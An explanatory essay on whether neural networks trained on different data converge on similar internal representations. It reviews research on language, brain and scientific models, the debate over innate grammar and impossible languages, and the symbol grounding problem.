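Prediction error fell throughout, so in the third phase the models moved closer to the truth but further from each other. To see how this is possible, suppose the true probabilities of four words are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

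| | Model A | Model B | Divergence of each from the truth | Divergence of A from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | the same | 0.64 bits | 0 bits |
| After | 0.7, 0.2, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.7, 0.05, 0.05, 0.2 | 0.10 bits | 0.30 bits |

At first the two models agree completely because neither has learned anything. Later both predict the most likely word correctly, but they make different mistakes about the less likely words.

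The smallest models never recovered from the third phase and ended training about as far apart as they had begun. Runs of the larger models agreed well on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. They agreed less on rare words at the end of training than at the start. Runs therefore agree last, if at all, on many of the words that express what people would call concepts. But these models are tiny by current standards, and the trend with size suggests that larger ones would agree better.

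Two training runs can produce similar representations early on and still differ in many of their predictions, because the probability of a rare word may depend on a difference too small to affect the similarity score much.

None of these studies settles whether compression contributes to agreement. In Pythia-160M, similarity stopped rising after about 3 per cent of training, but a model of that size may hardly compress at all. A better test would train several models with at least 7 billion parameters from different random starts and measure whether their representations grow more alike while each is compressing.

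## What compressed representations show about human language

Language models that compress text well end up with related representations. A model that encodes English in far fewer bits than its letters take up must have found patterns in English text, because no method can shorten a text without exploiting regularities in it. This only partly supports the conclusion that what the models share is the structure of language itself.

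A model may compress text well using patterns that people don't use, and more than one set of patterns may fit the same text. Suppose a set of texts contains only short sentences like "The dog barks" and "The dogs bark". A model could store the rule that a verb agrees with its subject, or the rule that it agrees with the nearest noun before it, and both would compress these texts equally well. The rules give different results only for sentences like "The dogs near the cat bark". Real text contains such sentences, so it can distinguish these two rules, but other rules may still fit it equally well. Text also can't show how a speaker's brain arrives at "bark", no matter how much of it is available.

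### How word counts produce circles, lines and maps

In many language models, the vectors for the months lie roughly in a circle, the vectors for years lie along a curved line, and a linear formula can recover a city's latitude and longitude from its vector. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace all three patterns to how often words occur near each other.

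Their theory starts with word embeddings, simpler models that give each word a single vector and learn only from counts of nearby words. Let $P_i$ be the probability of word i, and $P_{ij}$ the probability that words i and j occur within the same short stretch of text. If the vectors are long enough, their inner products approximate

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

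This is zero when two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and it stays close to the pointwise mutual information in Huh's derivation.

In Wikipedia, how often the names of two months appear together depends almost entirely on how far apart the months are in the year. Suppose we choose four months spaced three months apart, and each month's name appears near itself at three times the rate expected by chance, near the name of a month three months away at the chance rate, and near the name of the month six months away at a third of the chance rate. The formula then gives 1, 0 and −1 for these three cases.

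| | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| April | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| July | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| October | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The vectors (1, 0) for January, (0, 1) for April, (−1, 0) for July and (0, −1) for October have these inner products. They lie on a circle in calendar order, and any other set of vectors that fits the table is a rotation of this one. The model needs no information about the calendar beyond the counts.

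With all twelve months, a table that depends only on separation produces coordinates that rise and fall like waves over the year. For month x they are

$$a_1\cos\tfrac{2\pi x}{12},\quad a_1\sin\tfrac{2\pi x}{12},\quad a_2\cos\tfrac{4\pi x}{12},\quad a_2\sin\tfrac{4\pi x}{12},\ \dots$$

The slowest wave has the largest amplitude, so the two main directions show a circle. The faster waves add ripples in other directions.

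Years don't wrap around, so they form an open line, which has to bend. Suppose M is 1 for a year with itself and halves with every decade of separation. The squared distance between two years is then 2 − 2M, which is 1 for 1900 and 1910 and 1.5 for 1900 and 1920. On a straight line, two steps of length 1 would give a squared distance of 4, so the line must turn at 1910. A linear formula can still recover the year if it combines enough of the waves. Karkada and colleagues prove a limit on the squared error that falls by about half when the number of waves doubles. For a map, which has two dimensions, the same improvement takes about four times as many waves.

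In one model of the 48 contiguous US states, how often two states' names appear together depends only on the distance between the states' centres. The model's main directions of variation looked much like those in word embeddings and in a large language model, though this comparison was made by eye.

Karkada and colleagues then erased the counts for every pair of months from their Wikipedia table, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left out May, which is also a verb.) The circle survives partly because other words contain the same information. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. It also survives partly because the compression is lossy. The erased counts were only 144 entries in a table of 25,000 rows and columns. Vectors of 1,000 numbers can't reproduce the whole table, so they keep its strongest patterns,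 which come from the vocabulary as a whole.

This is good evidence that some shared geometry comes directly from text, and it explains why models of different designs have it. But the proofs cover word embeddings, and for large language models Karkada and colleagues show only that the predictions match well. Their theory applies to concepts that vary continuously, such as time and place, but doesn't explain how models arrange hierarchies, such as spaniels within dogs within animals.

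### The dispute over innate grammar

Noam Chomsky has long held that children are born with a universal grammar, a set of constraints on the languages that people can learn. Such a grammar would explain what human languages have in common and how children learn them so quickly. Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2023 that modern language models refute Chomsky's approach because they learn grammar from text without those constraints built in.

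Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued the opposite that year in the *New York Times*, writing that programs such as ChatGPT learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". If that is true, a model's success with English explains nothing about why human languages take the forms they do, because the model would have done just as well with forms that no child could learn.

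Neither argument settles what children are born with. A model that learns English without an innate grammar shows that a learner with enough text doesn't need one. But children receive far less language. BabyLM, a collection meant to resemble what an English-speaking child hears, has about 100 million words, and Llama 3's training text was more than 100,000 times as long. A child may need innate help that a model can replace with data. And a model that could learn impossible languages might still describe English correctly.

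### Tests on impossible languages

Chomsky's claim about models is testable if we can define an impossible language. According to *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024), the linguist Andrea Moro defines it as one in which a word's position in the sequence rigidly determines which words depend on each other. On this view, the rules of human grammars are based on phrases, not on counting words. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues point out in *Mission* (2024) that linguists have no agreed definition. The researchers therefore built a range of languages by altering English sentences. The table shows five of their rules applied to "She reads his long letters every night".

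| Language | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | A new random order for every sentence | long She night his every reads letters |
| Fixed shuffle | One random order for all sentences of the same length | letters his She every long night reads |
| Even–odd | Every other word first, then the rest | She his letters night reads long every |
| Partial reversal | Reverse everything after a randomly placed marker, R | She reads his R night every letters long |
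| Counting | Mark the verb as singular (S) or plural (P) four words later | She read his long letters every S night |

They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, from scratch on each language, with five runs per language. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction error. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to uncertainty among 20 equally likely tokens. GPT-2 learned English more efficiently than the altered languages. The random shuffle was the hardest to learn, followed by the fixed shuffles. Models trained on the counting languages also assigned higher probabilities to ungrammatical sentences than models trained on ordinary verb marking did.

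Kallini and colleagues conclude that their results challenge Chomsky's claim. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, reply that the hardest languages were hard for uninteresting reasons. A random shuffle has no word order to learn, and a fixed shuffle is in effect a separate random language for every sentence length. GPT-2 learned several of the other impossible languages almost as easily as English. One of these was partly reversed, a kind of language that Bowers and Mitchell had devised for a 2020 paper, the only experimental paper that Chomsky and his allies had cited.

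The linguist Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that Kallini's team did not compare impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on phrases. The control for the counting languages, for example, places the marker directly after the verb, which is also a fixed position. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) calls the ranking of the languages arbitrary, since no linguistic rule explains why one counts as more impossible than another. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) uses rules of rigid word position that are closer to Chomsky's examples. GPT-2 small again did not learn the natural and impossible languages equally well. The LSTM, an older kind of network, gave contrasting results, so the outcome may depend on the network's design.

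Larger models have less trouble learning Kallini's languages. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models of several sizes on them. The table gives the increase in perplexity over the matching version of ordinary English.

| Language | GPT-2 (0.1 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 84% | 34% | 39% | 39% |
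| Fixed shuffle | 58% | 22% | 23% | 17% |
| Even–odd | 30% | 13% | 12% | 10% |
| Counting words | 33% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Partial reversal | 10% | 6% | 5% | 3% |

Jia and colleagues attribute the improvement to size, and suggest that large models rely less on grammar and more on meaning. Their own results suggest another cause, which is the training the larger models had already received. Most of the drop occurs between GPT-2 and the smallest Qwen model, which has only about four times as many parameters but had already trained on 18 trillion tokens. From 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the gaps hardly change. The large models were also fine-tuned on the altered language after learning ordinary language, so they only had to learn a code for English. Learning such a code, much as a person who reads English could learn to read it backwards, is a different task from acquiring an impossible language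 as a first language.

Chomsky's claim that language models learn possible and impossible languages with "equal facility" does not hold for every impossible language, at least for small models trained from scratch. A weaker version seems right, because models easily learn some languages that linguists consider impossible for people. *Language Re-generation* (2026) argues that this is unsurprising, because a language that people cannot acquire can still be a well-defined problem that a network can solve.

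### Languages shaped by memory

A third explanation relies on information locality rather than innate grammar or unlimited learning. Kallini and colleagues describe this property of human languages, in which words that help predict each other tend to be close together. The even–odd rule breaks this pattern. In a ten-word sentence, it puts the first two words five places apart, so anyone using one to predict the other has to remember it for longer.

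Richard Futrell, one of Kallini's co-authors, and Michael Hahn argued in 2025 that languages are structured to limit how much a listener must remember to predict what comes next. On this account, memory limits could produce many features of grammar even if people inherit nothing specific to language. Text would then reflect the limits of human memory, and a model could learn the resulting patterns even though it can draw on thousands of earlier words. This would also explain why models learn natural languages more easily than most scrambled ones, since nearby clues are easier for almost any predictor to learn.

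Locality can't explain everything, however. Reversing a whole sentence keeps every pair of words the same distance apart, and it raised GPT-2's perplexity by only 1 per cent in Jia's tests. Kallini's team still counts full reversal as impossible, partly because it disrupts references such as pronouns, which usually follow the noun they refer to.

### What different languages share

Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) found in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* that models trained on different languages have similar representations, especially in their middle layers. This agrees with the earlier result that one rotation matches most words to their translations across models that each learned a single language. Both results suggest that the structure of these representations is not specific to English.

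Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, followed three multilingual models through training. At first the models represented each language separately, but these representations gradually merged. This convergence occurred within each individual model, and the researchers see it as consistent with compression. A model that stores information about dogs once, rather than separately for each language, has more capacity left for other information.

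A representation shared across languages can't capture everything a word conveys. Many languages have a word for roses, but *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate* notes that the word suggests romance in only some of them.

Neuroscientists have looked for the same structure in people. They usually give a model and a person in a brain scanner the same sentences or stories, then fit a linear formula that predicts the activity at each point in the brain from the model's vectors. The formula's accuracy on new material is called the brain score. Zada and colleagues used brain recordings of native speakers of English, Chinese and French who listened to the same story in their own languages. Formulas fitted to speakers of one language also predicted activity in speakers of the others, in regions that handle language and broader understanding.

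In a November 2026 paper in *Nature Neuroscience*, Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology extended this approach to speakers of 21 languages. They used vectors from multilingual models as a common numerical code for sentences in every language, and detected a shared process in the speakers' brains (Veerakone, 2026, *Many languages, one common neural code*). The evidence is that this code predicts brain activity in speakers of so many languages. The code alone isn't evidence, because multilingual models already represent translations similarly.

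Studies of bilingual people show a limit to this sharing. Gallant Lab's *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations* (2026) reports that English–Chinese bilinguals who read stories in both languages represented meaning in largely the same way in each, with finer differences that depended on the language. Another team recorded single neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, in four English–Spanish bilinguals. Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages* describes a shared organisation of concepts that resembled the geometry of a multilingual version of the language model BERT. The relations between concepts stayed the same across languages, but each language used its own "readout axes", according to Rice University's *How do bilingual brains navigate between languages?*. Two language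 models whose representations are related by a rotation differ in much the same way. Four participants are too few to show how general the neuron findings are.

### What a brain score measures

A brain score is easier to obtain than a match in distances. The formula can weight the few directions in a model's vectors that help predict brain activity and ignore the rest, so a model can score well even if most of its representation has no counterpart in the brain.

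López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 brain-scanning studies, 22 of which used such formulas, and concluded that the studies support the Platonic hypothesis. Several of the studies did find higher scores for larger models. But when Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones whose vectors were equally long, the larger models' advantage shrank or even reversed. Longer vectors give the formula more numbers to combine, which raises its score whatever the vectors contain, just as it inflates CKA.

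The review also includes a study by Hosseini and colleagues, in which models trained on 100 million words scored nearly as high as models trained on billions. Further improvement in prediction didn't raise the score. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that better models keep moving towards a representation that brains share. It fits better with the finding that similarity between language models appears early in training and then stops rising.

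Even a high similarity score between a model and the brain doesn't show how the brain processes language. In *No country for old linguists*, Murphy (2026) responds to researchers who propose language models as a "fully mechanistic model" of language. He accepts that similarity can help narrow down hypotheses about the brain's mechanism, but argues that it can't identify the mechanism by itself. A model and a brain could represent the same distinctions but compute them differently.

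### Symbols inside vectors

Linguists traditionally describe a sentence as a structure of symbols, with each word in a role such as subject or object. Vectors seem unsuited to representing this structure, because a model that simply added up the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" would represent "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" identically.

In August 2026, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested a solution that Paul Smolensky, one of the team, had proposed in 1990. Each word has a vector f, each role has a vector r, and the representation of a sentence is

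$$h = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

The product $f_i \otimes r_i$ is a table of every number in the word's vector multiplied by every number in the role's vector. W and b turn the sum of these tables into a vector of the right length. "Cats" as subject and "cats" as object contribute different tables, so word order affects the resulting vector.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the vectors that seven language models compute at the full stop after a sentence. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from the real vector, then gave that network the formula's approximation of the vector. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the network still recovered every word in the right place.

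For more complex sentences, roles based on a word's position, counted from both ends of the sentence, worked much better than roles based on grammar. The full stop's vector therefore seems to record mainly the order of the words. This matters for the dispute over grammar because Chomsky and Moro hold that human languages depend on phrase structure rather than linear order. But the result concerns only one token per sentence, and a model could represent grammar at other tokens.

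To test whether a model uses such structure, the team replaced the vectors for the input at every layer of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. The model's answers to arithmetic, logic, code and grammar problems stayed largely the same. Editing the vectors also had the expected effect. When the team moved "clever" from the subject's role to the object's in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if it had received "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

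These results show that symbols and vectors are compatible descriptions, and the edits show that the structure affects behaviour. But the results don't single out one set of symbols. McCoy and colleagues point out that a formula with more detailed roles can imitate one with simpler roles, so a good fit doesn't prove that the model makes every distinction in the formula. The roles needed to describe a network also depend on its task. Small networks that learned to reverse lists of letters kept track of position, but networks that learned to sort letters alphabetically were well described without it. The seven language models share a format for combining words and roles, but this doesn't require them to share the distances between representations.

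### Where people and models differ

In an *eLife* study, researchers compared brain scans with language models on sentences whose meaning depends on word order, such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people and models organised the meanings of such sentences differently.

This may seem to contradict McCoy's result, but a model can record who bit whom and still place the two sentences close together. Suppose that the word vectors are at right angles to each other, that all vectors have length 1, and that the subject and object roles have a cosine similarity of 0.8, while the verb's role is at right angles to both. Before the final step with W and b, the formula gives these similarities to "dog bit man":

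| Sentence | What changes | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| man bit dog | The two roles | (1 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3 = 0.87 |
| dog chased man | The verb | (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67 |

A linear formula could still recover the subject exactly, because the two role vectors differ. But in this model, swapping the dog and the man would change the representation less than replacing the verb would. If the role vectors were at right angles, the similarity between the original and swapped sentences would fall to 0.33, and the swap would become the larger change. People and models could therefore have the same information about a sentence but differ in which sentences they represent as similar.

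People and models also seem to organize individual concepts differently. In 2025 Chen Shani and colleagues compared language models with classic psychological data on how people categorize things. The models' broad categories largely matched people's, but the models were worse at capturing which members are typical, for example, that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. By the researchers' measure, the models also compressed information more efficiently than people, who kept detail that lowered their score. That detail can be useful because people use concepts to act as well as to describe. Someone trying to catch a bird, for example, needs to know whether it can fly.

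## Whether the agreement comes from shared data or from a shared world

Language models could have similar representations for at least three reasons. They could all be learning the structure of the world, as Huh and colleagues propose. They could be trained on many of the same web pages, written by people who already share concepts. Or, because their designs are similar, they could process any text in similar ways. These explanations are compatible, so the question is how much of the similarity each accounts for.

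Researchers can test whether the agreement comes from shared data or from a shared world by changing the data, the design or the domain. Shared data could mean that the models learned from the same documents, or that they learned from different documents whose writers had the same concepts.

| What the models share | Separate documents | Different designs | Data that people did not write |
|---|---|---|---|
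| The world | Similarity stays | Similarity stays | Similarity rises as models improve |
| Documents | Similarity falls | Similarity stays | Models with the same training set are most alike |
| Human concepts | Similarity stays | Similarity stays | Similarity disappears |
| A design | Similarity stays | Similarity falls | Models of the same design are most alike |

Separate documents can't distinguish a shared world from shared human concepts. That requires data that people did not write, or writers who think differently.

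Most comparisons of language models use models trained on some of the same documents. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) notes that Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo all draw on overlapping sources such as Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The Stanford swap experiment has the same limitation. Comparing language models with vision models removes most of the overlap, but the similarity is much weaker, and both kinds of data still reflect people's choices about what to write or photograph.

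How much a model's design affects similarity seems to depend on the score used. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared three models that use only earlier words with FLAN-T5, whose encoder also uses later ones. CKA was higher among the three than between any of them and FLAN-T5, but the nearest-neighbour score did not separate them from FLAN-T5. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports higher CKA for untrained models than for trained ones, whereas *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* reports almost no similarity between untrained models on its own measure.

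### Whether predicting text requires a model of the world

Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, argued for the shared-world explanation in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that to predict the next token well, a model has to understand "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". In his view, compressing the statistics of text requires finding what causes them. Because people write the text, a good predictor must also work out their thoughts, feelings and ideas. In a conversation that NVIDIA's *AI Opener* reports, he called what a network learns "a projection of the world", which is close to Huh's image of shadows.

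The argument is plausible for text that depends closely on physical facts. A model that represents the cycles of the moon and sun will predict the next entry in a tide table better than one that doesn't. But training rewards a model for matching what people write, whether or not it is true. Suppose that 70 per cent of sentences beginning "A goldfish's memory lasts" continue with "seconds", which is a myth, and 30 per cent with "months". A model that gives these words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average error (cross-entropy) of 0.61. One that gives the true answer a probability of 0.99 and the myth 0.01 has an error of 3.23. The first model could still represent the truth, since that would help it predict what a biologist would write.

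In a September 2025 interview with Patel, Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), rejected the idea that imitation builds a world model. He said language models mimic people, who do have a model of the world. Such a model would predict what will happen, he argued, whereas language models "have the ability to predict what a person would say". He added that they don't adjust when events turn out differently than expected.

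Patel later replied that the choice between "world model" and "model of humans" seems like a semantic debate. The label may not matter for his question, which was whether imitation gives models a useful start before they learn from real outcomes. But the distinction matters for convergence, because models of humans should agree only as much as humans do.

Two papers take a position in between. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues that language models learn the compressed model of the world that people use, rather than the world itself. *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) treats each sentence as a sample from a "collective world model", which a society builds from everything its members perceive and do. On this view, the world shapes language models only through human experience. Models should then agree about what people have noticed and discussed, but there is no reason to expect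 training on text alone to make them agree about anything else.

Sutskever has also attributed the agreement to shared data. In November 2025 Patel asked him why language models from different companies are so similar, even when their datasets might not overlap. "Maybe the datasets are not as non-overlapping as it seems," he replied, adding that pretrained models are much the same because they train on the same data. This is consistent with his earlier argument, because text could teach models about the world and two models could still learn the same things about it because they had the same text.

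### Experiments that vary the overlap

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small networks of the same design and varied the share of training examples that the two had in common, from none to all. The networks included image classifiers and a small language model trained on either Shakespeare or simple stories. In nearly every case, the similarity of the two networks' representations, measured by CKA, rose steadily with the overlap, both on data like the training data and on unfamiliar data.

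The two datasets had no examples in common, but they came from the same source. Two halves of Shakespeare contain different sentences but much the same vocabulary and style. The experiment therefore shows that sharing documents increases similarity, but it doesn't show what would happen if the statistics of the text also differed.

Li and colleagues trained two classifiers on the same images of coloured shapes and digits, but with different labels, to vary the task without varying the data.

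| Task overlap | Labels for the first network | Labels for the second network | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shape | Digit | 8 and 10 |
| Half (one of three versions) | Shape and digit | Shape and colour | 80 and 80 |
| Full | Shape, digit and colour | Shape, digit and colour | 800 and 800 |

CKA again rose with the overlap. But the labels also became more detailed, from one attribute per image to three, and this alone might make representations more similar. In Park's artificial world of cities, models became more alike when each learned more tasks, even if they shared no tasks.

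The mutual information between the amount of overlap and CKA was 0.360 for data overlap, 0.566 for task overlap and 0.747 when both increased together. These figures describe how predictably CKA changes with overlap, not how much it changes. They also come from different experiments, and the one for tasks used only one kind of network and one dataset. They are therefore poor evidence that shared tasks matter more than shared data.

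Park's experiment is better evidence for a shared world, because its models agreed without having any questions in common. In a model trained on all seven tasks, the main directions of variation formed a recognisable world map. But the model didn't always use that map as a single store of facts. Park added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and continued training with questions about them. When those questions were mainly about distances, the model could use the new cities only for distances. But questions about angles improved its answers on all the other tasks.

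### Models of molecules and materials

One way to test this is to compare scientific models, whose training data contains little human prose. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 59 models, most of them built for molecules, materials or proteins. Some take the three-dimensional coordinates of atoms as input, and others take strings of characters that encode a molecule's atoms and how they connect.

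For small molecules, string models and coordinate models were less similar to each other than models with the same kind of input, but more similar than any pair of vision and language models in Huh's study. The researchers explain that these molecules stay close to their most stable shapes, so a string contains most of the information in the coordinates. Huh's proof requires each kind of observation to identify the same underlying event, and strings and coordinates nearly meet that condition here.

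The models also seemed to converge. The more accurately a model predicted the energy of a material, the more it resembled UMA Medium, the best of them. But the test materials came from OMat24, a dataset that UMA and many of the other models had trained on. Training on OMat24 would make a model both more accurate on these materials and more like UMA. The trend also appeared within families of models, which makes shared training data less likely to be the whole explanation.

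Shared data had a large effect on how similar the models were for familiar materials. An eSEN model trained on OMat24 was more similar to an EqV2 model trained on the same data than to an eSEN model trained on another dataset, even though eSEN and EqV2 are different designs.

The pattern changed on OMol25, a collection of larger and more complex molecules that most of the materials models had not been trained on. Almost all the models performed poorly, yet their representations contained nearly the same information, and models of the same design were most alike. Scores for the overall arrangement were higher than on familiar materials, while scores for close neighbours were lower. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the representations had collapsed and lacked information needed to describe these molecules. Models can therefore agree because they all lack the same information.

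MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its representations did not resemble those of the other good models. The researchers think it found a solution specific to those molecules, because it did worse than a more typical model on a broader chemical benchmark.

Even on familiar matter, the agreement between these models may come from how their training data was produced rather than from matter itself. Many of them learned from energies and forces that researchers had calculated with density functional theory, an approximate method from quantum physics, so they could share the method's errors as well as the regularities of nature.

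### Galaxies, brain recordings and the effects of actions

A galaxy's image and its spectrum are different kinds of data with a common physical cause. The image shows the galaxy's shape and colours, while the spectrum shows how much light it emits at each wavelength. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues tested 11 families of models without any further training on astronomical data. They measured how well a linear formula could use the models' representations to recover each galaxy's redshift (a guide to its distance), its mass in stars and its rate of star formation. Models whose representations gave better results also agreed more on which galaxies were nearest neighbours, even when one model processed images and the other spectra. There was no such link when similarity was measured with CKA.

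This result supports the shared-world explanation because human descriptions can't easily account for it. It supports the Aristotelian form of that explanation, which concerns neighbours rather than the overall arrangement. The neighbour score can still reflect fairly coarse similarities, as Koepke's team showed for pictures and text. For example, two galaxies might be neighbours in both kinds of data mainly because they are equally far away.

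Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Brain*, studied 14 models trained on EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. They used recordings of six people who watched three hours of the television series *The Big Bang Theory*. To calibrate the threshold for agreement between two models, they shifted one model's whole sequence in time relative to the other's, so that the tenth minute in one might line up with the fortieth in the other. Ordinary shuffling would have set the threshold too low, because recordings from neighbouring moments resemble each other.

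In one model family, larger models shared more neighbours with the vision model DINOv2, but the similarity after shifting rose at about the same rate. The apparent trend with size therefore came from the models' sensitivity to slow changes over time, which any two recordings might have in common.

EEG models that better captured basic features of the signal, such as its power in different frequency bands, were more similar to EEG models from other families on both the neighbour score and CKA. Model size did not consistently predict similarity. The better EEG models also had higher CKA with language models that processed captions of the scenes, but did not consistently share more neighbours with them. In the galaxy study, only the neighbour score showed a trend. The EEG data came from six viewers of one television series, which is too little to show which pattern is more general.

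Sutton's objection doesn't apply to models that predict what happens after an action. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained such models in five simulated environments, including a maze and an object-pushing task. Each model had a fixed vision network, which differed between models, and a predictor, which always had the same transformer design. They compared the predictors with one that used a small version of DINOv2.

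With two other transformer-based vision networks, SigLIP and MAE, the predictors became more similar to this reference over training in most environments. Early in training, the predictors were usually less alike than their vision networks, and their similarity often recovered as they learned, so it wasn't simply carried over from the vision networks.

The predictor with ResNet, an older convolutional design, remained the least similar to the reference. It was also much worse at pushing the object, succeeding in 26 per cent of trials against 90 per cent for the reference. But poor performance can't be the only reason for the low similarity, because in the maze it succeeded in 76 per cent of trials, slightly more than three larger DINOv2 versions (72 to 74 per cent) that were far more similar to the reference. Learning the same dynamics therefore increased similarity only among some designs.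 All the models learned each environment from the same kind of experience, so the study can't show whether the similarity came from a shared world or from shared data.

### Separate corpora and invented worlds

The closest test on real text uses models that each learned a single language from separate documents. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* compared models of nine languages, in 36 pairs. The researchers found that at most 0.1 per cent of the non-English training text was English. They gave the models the same sentences in translation. In the last layer, CKA averaged 0.78 for matching sentences and 0.17 when they shuffled the sentence pairs.

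Similarity rose as the training text for each language grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, though the models for the two larger amounts were also bigger. The result also held for five models of about 1 billion parameters from different research groups, so one team's design choices can't explain it. When the researchers took an English model's vector for a country, rotated it, and inserted it into a German model, the German model's answer changed in most cases to that country's capital.

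This is strong evidence that language models don't need the same documents to become similar. Zada and colleagues found the same with separate English, Chinese and French models. But all these texts come from people who live in one world and share many concepts, so we can't tell from these results whether the shared world or the shared concepts matter. The structure of the languages also affects how similar the models are. Similarity, measured by CKA, was 0.82 for English and German but only 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic, and differences in syntax predicted it better than the quality of the models did.

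Older text could help, because people's concepts change while the physical world largely stays the same. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7.24 billion parameters, trained on 54 billion tokens of text from before 1913. One could compare its representations with those of a model trained only on recent text, especially for subjects that people now understand differently. If the 1913 model arranged those subjects as writers of its time did, human concepts would explain the agreement between models better than the physical world does.

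Artificial languages give researchers more control. In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, a program generates each sentence from a tree of hidden symbols. Each symbol expands into two on the level below, so four steps produce a sentence of 16 tokens. Two languages share the rules for the upper levels but have different rules and symbols below. For example, one hidden symbol might become "ba ko" in the first language and "ti mu" in the second. Sentences that come from the same upper levels count as translations.

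Transformers trained separately on the two languages developed similar representations of translated sentences, mainly in their middle layers. The similarity was weaker when the languages shared fewer levels. According to the theory, this is because a model that predicts the next token as well as possible has to infer the hidden symbols from the tokens so far and then work back down to the next token. The early and late steps depend on the particular language, while the middle ones involve symbols that both languages share.

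A common hidden structure is therefore enough to make separately trained models agree, without shared words or documents. But the symbols at the top of the tree don't refer to anything, so they could equally well represent facts about the world or human concepts.

An experiment to separate these explanations would need an invented world and two groups of simulated writers who think about it differently. Suppose the world contains red and green birds and fish. One group mostly writes about things of the same colour together, and the other about things of the same kind, but both mention every object's colour and kind, so each corpus contains all the facts. If models trained on the two corpora arranged the objects in the same way, the world would explain their agreement. If each model instead grouped the objects as its own writers did, the writers' concepts would explain the arrangement. Park's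 cities provide a known world without writers, and the artificial languages provide separate texts without a world behind them, so the remaining step is to combine the two.

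## Whether shared structure can fix what words mean

A language model can place "dog" close to "wolf" and far from "jellyfish" without having encountered any of these animals. If a vision model arranges photographs of them in the same way, both models represent the same relations between the animals. Philosophers disagree about whether such relations could connect the word "dog" to dogs. Whatever makes that connection is usually called grounding. Language researchers were also divided in a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), in which about half of respondents agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

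### The dictionary, the octopus and Newman's objection

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asks how anyone could learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each word leads only to more words. Learning Chinese this way as a second language would be difficult, but codebreakers manage something similar with ancient scripts because they already have a first language and experience of the world. Learning it as a first language seems impossible to him, because nothing connects the symbols to anything except other symbols.

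In Harnad's solution, a system needs records of what its senses receive, so that it can tell how alike two horses look. It also needs detectors for the features that distinguish horses from mules and everything else. "Horse" is then the name of whatever those detectors pick out. Once some words are connected to the senses in this way, definitions can use them to give other words meaning. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what "zebra" means by reading that a zebra looks like a horse with stripes.

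Harnad was writing about programs that manipulate symbols with arbitrary shapes. A language model's vectors are less arbitrary, since words with similar uses get similar vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that this similarity doesn't seem to help fix what words mean, because the vectors still only record how words relate to other words.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a thought experiment in 2020 in which two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering the messages itself. Bender and Koller think it would eventually fail, for example when an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult. They define meaning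 as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, and the octopus has access only to the expressions.

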